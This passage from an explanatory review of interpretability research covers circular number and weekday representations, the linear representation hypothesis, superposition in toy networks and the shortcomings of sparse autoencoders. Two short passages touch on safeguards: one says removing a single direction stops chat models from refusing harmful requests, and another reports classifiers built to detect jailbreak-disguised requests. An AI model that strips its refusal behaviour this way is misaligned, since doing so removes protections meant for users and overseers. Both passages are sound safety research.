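GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a shape in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it. In the other two models, the team tested whether the circle affected the answer. They moved the activation at the starting day to a different day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, where no real prompt had put it, and found that the angle determines which day the model uses.

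This is strong evidence that the models use the circle. It doesn't by itself show that they add angles as in the calculation above, since they might use something like the pizza method instead.

When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases like "very early on Monday", the activation moved from Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. We would have no reason to expect these shifts if the model had seven separate one-dimensional features, one for each day, whose directions happened to lie in a plane.

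It is less certain how common such features are. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features that the team scored automatically. The team found few other examples it could interpret, and doesn't know whether few exist, the others have more than two dimensions, or the method misses them.

### Helices, curves and onions

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a related shape for numbers in 2025. In three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, the activation for a number a is approximately a fixed linear map of the list

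a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while the others go round in circles, so together they trace a kind of helix. For example, 23 and 33 are at the same place on the circle with period 10, because they end in the same digit, but they are at different heights. The models appear to use this helix when they add two numbers.

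Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied counting in the same year. A model continuing a text with a limited line width must start a new line when the next word won't fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line and represents this count along a curve that winds through several dimensions. If the counts lay along a straight line, small steps between them would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish, and large steps would make the vectors for high counts very long. The curve keeps all the vectors at a similar length while nearby counts still have similar vectors. Attention heads then rotate the curve so that the count lines up with the line width when the current line is almost full.

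In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an even stranger example in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a single running memory. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence, and the networks stored each token's position in the length of a vector rather than its direction. To use made-up numbers, a vector of length 1 might mean that the word "cat" came first, and a vector in the same direction with length 0.1 that "cat" came second. The researchers compared these different lengths to the layers of an onion. So far there is no evidence that large transformers, which have a different architecture, store much information this way.

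Small transformers trained on artificial sequences have also produced fractal representations. Lee and colleagues conclude from the circles and onions that some features that networks use are not straight directions. The strong version of the hypothesis, read literally, is therefore false.

### The reply that circles are linear too

Chris Olah answered Engels and colleagues in a July 2024 note for Anthropic. He admitted that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run two claims together. One is that every feature has a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he considers much more important. It requires two things:

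1. A model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
2. Making a feature's vector longer or shorter changes how strongly the feature is present, and not what it means.

A circle can meet both conditions. Suppose the plane for days occupies two entries of the stream and a third entry represents French. Wednesday in a French text is then (−0.22, 0.97, 1), the sum of (−0.22, 0.97, 0) for Wednesday and (0, 0, 1) for French. A linear map can read either part without the other affecting the result. Doubling the Wednesday part keeps its angle at 102.9 degrees, so it still represents Wednesday, but more strongly.

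The circles in GPT-2 fit this description. Engels and colleagues found that their radius varied with the intensity of the feature, so the shape as a whole was closer to a cone. They have since accepted Olah's distinction and call the circles linear in his sense, but not one-dimensional. They also restated the superposition hypothesis to allow for such features:

activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

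Each f is now a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day, and each V is a matrix that places the list in its own small region of the stream.

Olah's reply also explains why probes and steering vectors worked before researchers considered circular representations. Each point on a circle has its own direction from the centre, so someone who only wants to know whether the day is Wednesday will find a direction for Wednesday. That direction alone doesn't show how the days are related, which the model needs for the arithmetic.

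The new version of the hypothesis still rules out some results, though it is reasonable to suspect that the reply saves the hypothesis by changing it. One result it rules out is the onion, where a vector's length determines which concept it represents and not just how strongly. The onion occurs in at least one kind of network, so the new version is false there.

The number helix is harder to judge. Doubling the vector for 20 doubles its height, which suggests 40, but it also makes the circles larger than those of any ordinary number. One could treat height as a separate feature whose strength is the size of the number, and the vector would again be a sum of features. But being able to divide a shape into features after seeing it makes the new version easier to defend than it should be.

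Allowing features to have more dimensions creates a similar problem. Any set of activations fits in a space with enough dimensions, so an entire residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could count as a single feature. The claim would then be trivially true of every model. It is informative only if features have far fewer dimensions than the stream, and nobody has set a limit on how many they can have.

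Olah came close to making a prediction in his note. He observed that neighbouring points on a smooth curve have almost the same direction, which makes them hard for a model to tell apart. He suspected that models bend such curves through more dimensions than they seem to need, so dimensions that look like noise may be important. More than a year later, researchers described a winding curve for line length in Claude, which is the kind of curve he suspected. But he didn't specify which features would curve or by how much.

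### What a testable claim looks like

Almost everyone accepts the weak version, that models represent *some* features linearly. Lee and colleagues regard it as the hardest version to deal with because no experiment can refute it. If a feature turns out to be circular, a defender can say it wasn't one of the linear ones. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested, a problem physicists don't have because the universe stays the same while they study it.

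Whether the same measurements support the linear representation hypothesis can depend on which feature we choose. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If one of its neurons has an activation equal to the squared distance, we could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

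The survey's remedy is to make every claim name four things: the model, the location in the model, the feature and the data. A feature is then linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over the data of loss(W × activation + b, feature) ≤ ε

where the loss measures how wrong the probe is and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. For example, one could claim that a linear probe on the middle layers of Othello-GPT identifies "mine", "yours" and "empty" with at least 95% accuracy in random legal games. This could easily have been false. The same claim about black and white *is* false.

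Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a model forming a representation and using it. Only an intervention can establish use. For example, Michael Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's activations arrange the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U shape, but their experiments indicated that this arrangement played no causal role.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. Depending on the claim, a feature can be a step from one activation to another, a direction that a probe reads, one term in a sum, or a subspace with several dimensions. These are different mathematical objects, even when a computer stores them as lists of numbers of the same length.

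For example, suppose an activation has two entries, and switching a text from English to French moves it by (1, 1), but the second entry also varies a great deal with the topic. The best probe for French may then be (1, 0), which ignores the second entry. Adding (1, 0) to steer the model would move only the first entry, and might produce an activation that no French text has. Rescaling the stream to double the first entry would change the English-to-French step to (2, 1) and the probe to (0.5, 0). Researchers nevertheless often use a probe as a steering vector, or compare the two by their angle.

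Even a single study can shift between different claims about directions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. They caused refusals by adding a vector at its full length, and prevented them by removing everything along its direction. But as Yao and colleagues point out, the vector's length affects only the first method. The two results are about different objects, a vector of a specific length and a direction, so they support each other less directly than the phrase "a single direction" suggests.

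These demands would make individual claims much easier to check, but a list of thousands of tested combinations of model, layer, feature and dataset is not the general paradigm Tan wanted. To make it general, we would need a rule for which combinations are linear, and Lee and colleagues say that there isn't one yet. The best candidate so far is how often terms occur together in training. Another suggestion is that models prefer linear representations because these take little computation to read, since every neuron and attention head begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix. That would explain why directions are so common, but it doesn't help us predict the exceptions.

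A sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can find almost any algorithm in a network, even an untrained one, so nonlinear methods don't easily solve the problems with linear ones. Linear probes and steering remain useful partly because they are too simple to perform the model's computation themselves. A researcher studying a particular concept can reasonably start by assuming its representation is linear, test that assumption by intervening on the model, and look for a curved representation when the concept has a natural order or is cyclic.

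## Does superposition explain why neurons look tangled?

If models represent features as directions, the most convenient directions for researchers would be individual neurons, because they could then go through a layer and write down what each neuron detects. Researchers have some reason to expect this in an MLP, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a feature with its own neuron doesn't get mixed up with others. The residual stream has no such natural axes.

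Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Some neurons in image models respond to both poetry and dice. Neurons that respond to only one thing seem even rarer in language models. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 explanations (fewer than 2%) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation.

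Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, warns against confusing polysemanticity with the superposition hypothesis, the leading theory of its cause. According to this hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must serve several features. But neurons could be polysemantic for other reasons.

Whether a neuron looks tangled depends on which inputs count as unrelated. A neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks may simply detect the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to words with several meanings and found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form.

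### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests the theory on networks so small that the researchers choose the features themselves. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

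x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by W does the compression, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the features back, and b is a list of constants, called biases, that the network learns to add. Training minimises

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature i.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

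To see how a pentagon can work, number the features 1 to 5 around it. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is 0.309, and for features two steps apart it is −0.809. Give every vector a squared length of 1.447 and every output a bias of −0.447. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The output for feature 2 is 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and the output for feature 3 is negative, so ReLU turns it into 0. The network has restored the input perfectly, but it makes mistakes when two features are present:

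| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network detects neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. Such errors are called interference. The pentagon produces fewer of them as sparsity rises, because the share of inputs containing two or more features falls from about 26% at 80% sparsity to about 8% at 90%.

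The numbers in this example suit features at full strength. A feature active alone at strength 0.5 would come out as only 0.28. The trained networks had to handle features at all strengths, so they used a slight negative bias as a compromise.

Without ReLU, storing extra features would never be worthwhile. The output for feature 3 would be −1.62 whenever feature 1 was present alone, and the network could not remove this error.

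### When sharing a dimension pays

Elhage and colleagues also studied the simplest possible choice, with two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions. Let p be the probability that each feature is present, and let the importance be 1 for the first feature and I for the second. If the network ignores the second feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average, which gives an expected loss of

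I (p/3 − p²/4)

If it stores both in opposite directions, with no bias, the expected loss is

(1 + I) p²/6

The second formula contains only p² because sharing causes errors only when both features are present. The loss from sharing therefore falls much faster than the loss from ignoring a feature as features become rarer. For two equally important features, sharing is better than ignoring one if each is present less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only if each is present less than 16% of the time.

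The trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, having it share the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar trade-off in economic terms. Each feature receives a share of the network's limited capacity, and features share neurons only when giving any of them a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount.

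### From toy networks to neurons

The compressed layer in the pentagon example has no nonlinear function, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, more neurons represented several features, and a single network could contain both kinds of neuron.

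Networks can also calculate with features that share neurons. Computing the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features this way. But when the inputs were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features. Many of their neurons had one strong feature and some weaker ones. Neurons in language models often look similar, with a clear meaning when they are most active but other meanings at lower activations.

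Real models offer some more direct support. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. In the early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases but together picked out one phrase, such as "social security". In an invented example, one neuron responds to "social security" and "apple pie", and another to "social security" and "blood pressure", so only "social security" activates both.

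These early neurons also tended to have large input weights and negative biases, which filter out interference in the toy networks. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single broad feature, such as the text being Python code. This fits the theory well, because there are many two-word phrases and each is rare, while a broad context such as Python applies to every token of a long document. But the researchers could not show that these neurons respond to nothing else.

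### How many features could fit

A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out what this allows. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims:

- **Linear representation:** the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions.
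- **Linear accessibility:** for every feature there is a linear probe that recovers its strength to within a small error ε.

The pentagon satisfies only the claim about representation, because a linear probe along feature 1's direction also gives a positive reading when only feature 2 is present.

Suppose a layer has to store m features, of which at most k are present at once. If later computation may use any method to recover them, then a number of neurons on the order of

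k log(m/k)

is enough, by classical results in a field called compressed sensing. If a linear probe must recover each feature, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of

k² log m

neurons is enough, and that at least on the order of

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

is necessary. The k² comes from interference adding up. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d. In the worst case, k features all push a probe's reading the same way, for a total error of about k/√d. To keep this below ε, d must be at least k²/ε².

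For a million features, the two sufficient numbers grow as follows, leaving out constants:

| Features present at once | Any method of recovery | Linear probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 115 | 1,382 |
| 100 | 921 | 138,155 |

The table leaves out constants, so it shows rates of growth rather than actual layer sizes. The required layer size grows quickly with the number of features present at once, but slowly with the total number of features, m. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles log m.

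Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes does not improve the rate of growth, even though both help in the pentagon. But their bounds cover every possible combination of k features, including combinations that no text contains, so a real model might need fewer neurons.

These results answer the objection that superposition could not store enough features to be useful, but they don't show that models use this capacity. Each neuron in the next layer reads only one direction, so a layer with a few thousand neurons can't read millions of features individually. Garg and colleagues leave open how several layers could use so many features.

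### Scaling laws from overlapping vectors

Language models' loss falls smoothly as they get larger, roughly as a power of their size, and researchers disagree about why. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives such a law from superposition. This makes the theory of superposition more credible, because it wasn't developed to explain scaling.

They used a version of the toy network with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and varied its width m. They also controlled how many features it stored by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. When the network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions, its loss came from the features it left out. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

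When the network stored nearly all the features, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the loss from interference depends on the square of the overlap between feature directions, which is about 1/m on average. Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the loss. But the loss fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest.

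Liu and colleagues then fitted the formula

loss = C / m^α + constant

to four families of open language models, GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The theory predicts that α is 1, and they measured 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. The overlaps between the models' word vectors also shrank roughly as 1/m.

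This is the theory's most impressive quantitative success, since the value of 1 was derived from geometry rather than fitted to language data. But both measurements are about two error margins below 1, and researchers already knew roughly how loss depends on size. Larger models are also deeper, so the team had to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. Another theory, in which wider networks average out more noise, also predicts 1/m, though it mainly applies to networks with more parameters than they need.

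We also learn little about neurons from this result. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores. If a model represents 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions, their vectors have to overlap, so no experiment was needed to establish superposition there. This superposition doesn't explain why a neuron in a middle layer responds to both poetry and dice.

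### Other ways to get a tangled neuron

A layer can have enough neurons for all its features and still not give each feature its own neuron. In the earlier example with French at (0.6, 0.8) and past tense at (0.8, −0.6), both entries respond to both features, although the layer has two dimensions and only two features. Training can produce this by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work from 2024 by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough room for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes led two features to share a neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations could keep them there. Chan saw something similar in small experiments, where even very wide networks learned perfect but polysemantic solutions.

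Some calculations need mixtures. A simple way for an MLP to multiply x and y is to use

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximate the squares with ReLU neurons. A neuron that helps to compute (x + y)² responds when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic to someone who varies one number at a time. Similarly, a reader of Chan's essay imagined a researcher who knows little physics studying a neuron that tracks entropy. It responds when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it represents two unrelated things.

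Neurons may also look tangled because of composition, which *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes from superposition, though people often use one term for both. For example, a layer with nine neurons, four for colours and five for shapes, can represent 20 kinds of coloured shape. If we count each coloured shape as a feature, there are more features than neurons and every neuron responds to several of them, but if we count colours and shapes as the features, each neuron responds to only one. Whether a layer is in superposition can therefore depend on how we define a feature.

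*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether features are directions and suggests that superposition may cause only some polysemantic neurons. As Chan describes its experiments on an image classifier, scaling one layer's activations changed their meaning later in the network. This conflicts with Olah's condition that a vector's length should affect only how strongly a feature is present. But the classifier normalises its activations differently from modern transformers, so the result may not apply to them.

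Chan has not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real language model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity. Misaligned features and mixtures seem to be poor explanations for neurons whose meanings have nothing in common. Still, a list of what a neuron responds to is compatible with all of these explanations.

### Telling the explanations apart

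If a layer has no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons, a change of axes can give each feature its own axis. Under superposition, the layer has more features than dimensions, so no change of axes can do this. Polysemantic neurons can appear in both cases, so the survey treats them as weak evidence of superposition. For stronger evidence, it says researchers should use a specified method to recover more distinct features than the layer has dimensions.

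Widening the layer is a less reliable test. Results from toy networks suggest that each neuron should respond to a single feature once the layer has room for every feature, but accidental tangling can persist in a wide network. A language model may also have too many features for any layer we could practically build.

More specifically, the theory predicts that features share neurons less when they occur together more often. In the toy networks, features that often occurred together ended up at right angles when there was room, and features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. One could test the prediction by training two language models on texts that differ only in how often two topics appear together, then checking whether the topics share neurons less in the model that saw them together more often.

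The most direct test of superposition is to look for interference between features. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together make feature 2 look active when it isn't, and anyone who knows the features' directions can predict this error. If the features were misaligned with the neurons but not in superposition, the error wouldn't occur, because the next layer could read each feature exactly. In a language model, a researcher could write texts that combine two features that rarely occur together and check whether the predicted third feature also appears.

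Interference also appears in the weights. In the pentagon, WᵀW connects feature 1 to the output for feature 2, although the task doesn't require this connection. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general and not just on one prompt.

Running the interference test on a language model requires knowing its features and their directions. The toy experiments met this requirement because the researchers chose the features themselves. In real models, researchers usually find features through dictionary learning, which already assumes that activations are sums of many sparse features.

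## Do sparse autoencoders find the units a model really uses?

If the linear representation and superposition hypotheses are both true, each activation is a sum of feature directions, and a layer has more features than dimensions but uses only a few at a time. Finding the features is then a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, in which the goal is to find a large set of directions such that each vector in a dataset is roughly the sum of a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this method in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. For language models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the language model's activations.

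### How the method works

An SAE takes an activation x from one place in a model. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Many papers call latents "features", but this assumes that they match what the model represents, which is the point in dispute. Training minimises

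|x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the tradeoff between lower error and a sparser list. The directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths (TopK).

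An SAE can identify the wrong features when several are present at once, so the method depends on sparsity, meaning that such combinations are rare. In the pentagon from the toy networks, five features share two dimensions, so many combinations of strengths give the same activation. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points along feature 2. An SAE can rebuild this activation from latents 1 and 3, with total strength 2, or from latent 2 alone, with strength 0.62. It will use latent 2 because that takes less total strength, even though feature 2 is absent.

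An SAE's latents come without labels, so a researcher or a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a label, such as "Arabic script". To score the label, another model uses it to predict where the latent will be active in new passages. This tests only what the latent responds to, so researchers study its effects by changing its strength and observing the output of the model being studied.

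A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output:

W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

An SAE describes the information at one point in the model, while a transcoder replaces a step of the computation with a sparse one. This makes transcoders useful for building attribution graphs, which trace how a model processes a single prompt.

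### Early successes

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms, which they feared might recover features the model itself couldn't access. An SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as an MLP layer.

"Towards Monosemanticity" mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When the latent was strongly active, the share was 98%. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A member of the research team also rated the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where scores above 8 meant fairly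 interpretable.

Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. The latents also had sensible effects on the output. This is good evidence that the model uses them, because the SAE's training did not use the output.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle of the residual stream. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

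One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the team set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to a misspelt variable name in code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up on correct code made the model invent an error message, and turning it down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

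These results pass the test of intervention, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* also shows that the dictionary was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have one dedicated to something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

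### Splitting and absorption

Latents split when the dictionary gets larger. If a model has a fixed set of features, a larger dictionary should find more of them without changing those already found. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in an SAE with 512 latents. With 4,096 latents there were three: one for letters, one for digits and one for data that encoded ordinary text. In Claude, a latent for San Francisco became two in the next larger SAE and eleven in the largest.

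Splitting alone is not a serious problem. Bricken and colleagues suggested that true features come in tight clusters, which a small dictionary groups together and a larger one separates. But this explanation holds only if the larger dictionary's latents are closer to the true features, and later experiments cast doubt on that.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a word's first letter, a property whose correct value is always known. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When the team removed that part, the "short" latent no longer affected how the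 model spelled "short".

This is called absorption, and it lowers the SAE's loss, which penalizes the total strength of the active latents. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles. Using a latent for each gives a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, combining the two directions doesn't make the reconstruction less accurate.

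To confirm the cause, the team made artificial activations from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. The team also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not eliminate it. A latent labelled "deception" could therefore be inactive on one kind of deception, and a researcher who read only the passages that activate it would not notice.

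### Supposedly atomic latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs of any size find a complete set of indivisible units. They first added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, so they carried information it lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated information it already had.

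They then trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. The first had 49,152 latents from GPT-2, and the second approximated each one's direction by combining about four items from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into items that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Many of these items resembled latents from an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that the larger SAE's latents include compounds of the smaller one's. The breakdowns explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may be partly a unit of its own.

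Tan used a snake, a giraffe and a dog to illustrate how clustering can pass for discovery. In a version with invented numbers, a model stores only two properties of an animal, whether it has legs and whether it is long. An SAE could learn those two properties or one latent per animal:

| Animal | Activation (legs, long) | Total strength with a latent per property | Total strength with a latent per animal |
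| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Snake | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Giraffe | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, but the penalty favours the one with a latent per animal. A researcher would find a latent that responds only to giraffes, give it a label that scores perfectly, and conclude that the model has a giraffe feature. Turning the latent up would make the model talk about giraffes. But the model has features only for legs and length, so it treats a crocodile much like a giraffe, which someone who believed in the giraffe feature would have no reason to expect.

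### Different seeds and untrained models

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with its best match in the other and counted it as shared if the two had similar encoder and decoder vectors. In Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large, they shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the others.

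Many of the unmatched latents had good labels, so a single SAE misses interpretable directions that another would find. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, larger dictionaries reduced it, and older SAEs with the ReLU penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest that curved features could partly explain the differences. A circle of weekdays, for example, has no natural division into separate directions, so each SAE might divide it differently.

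A more basic worry is that good labels may reveal little about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Labels scored near chance in a control test that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

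The random copies can score well because text is sparse before any model processes it. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "span" or "file". But latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same in a one-layer model with shuffled weights. The experiment means that an average label score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

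Researchers can check the latents directly only when they know the true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. This makes the 65% of variance explained that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude much less reassuring. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that in real models, the set of active latents also shifts when someone paraphrases a sentence, partly because the model's own processing changes.

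These results are consistent with linear representation and superposition. Chanin and colleagues built artificial features that were linear and sparse, and the SAE still failed to recover them correctly. But SAEs provide much less evidence for the two hypotheses than they seemed to, since they can produce clean latents whether or not the model has matching features. They also can't supply the reliable list of directions needed to test for interference in a language model.

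### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on requests disguised with certain jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) and tested the classifiers on other jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

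An ordinary linear probe on the activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data, while about 20 latents could but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. After this and similar results from others, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

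*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, compared classifiers built on SAE latents with logistic regression on the raw activations across many datasets. The four test conditions were scarce labels, unbalanced labels, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression did better on average in all four. The SAEs did better on some individual datasets, so the team also tried combining them with simpler methods, but none of the combinations they tried consistently beat the simpler methods alone.

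AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published the same year, tests steering as well as detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either. For steering, prompting the model to bring up a concept worked better than any method of changing its activations. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied to the DeepMind team that these experiments don't test what they seem to. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of the property it must detect. Similarly, another reader argued that the model may have its own concept that overlaps with "harmful intent" without matching it. A latent for that concept would do worse on the researchers' labels but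 reveal more about the model.

Both points are fair, and they weaken the results as evidence about what SAEs find. But the results still count against the claim that SAEs are useful for detection, and the loss of information in the reconstruction is a fault on any view. Smith and colleagues also based their conclusion on the accumulated failures, arguing that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods.

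### Finding what nobody has labelled

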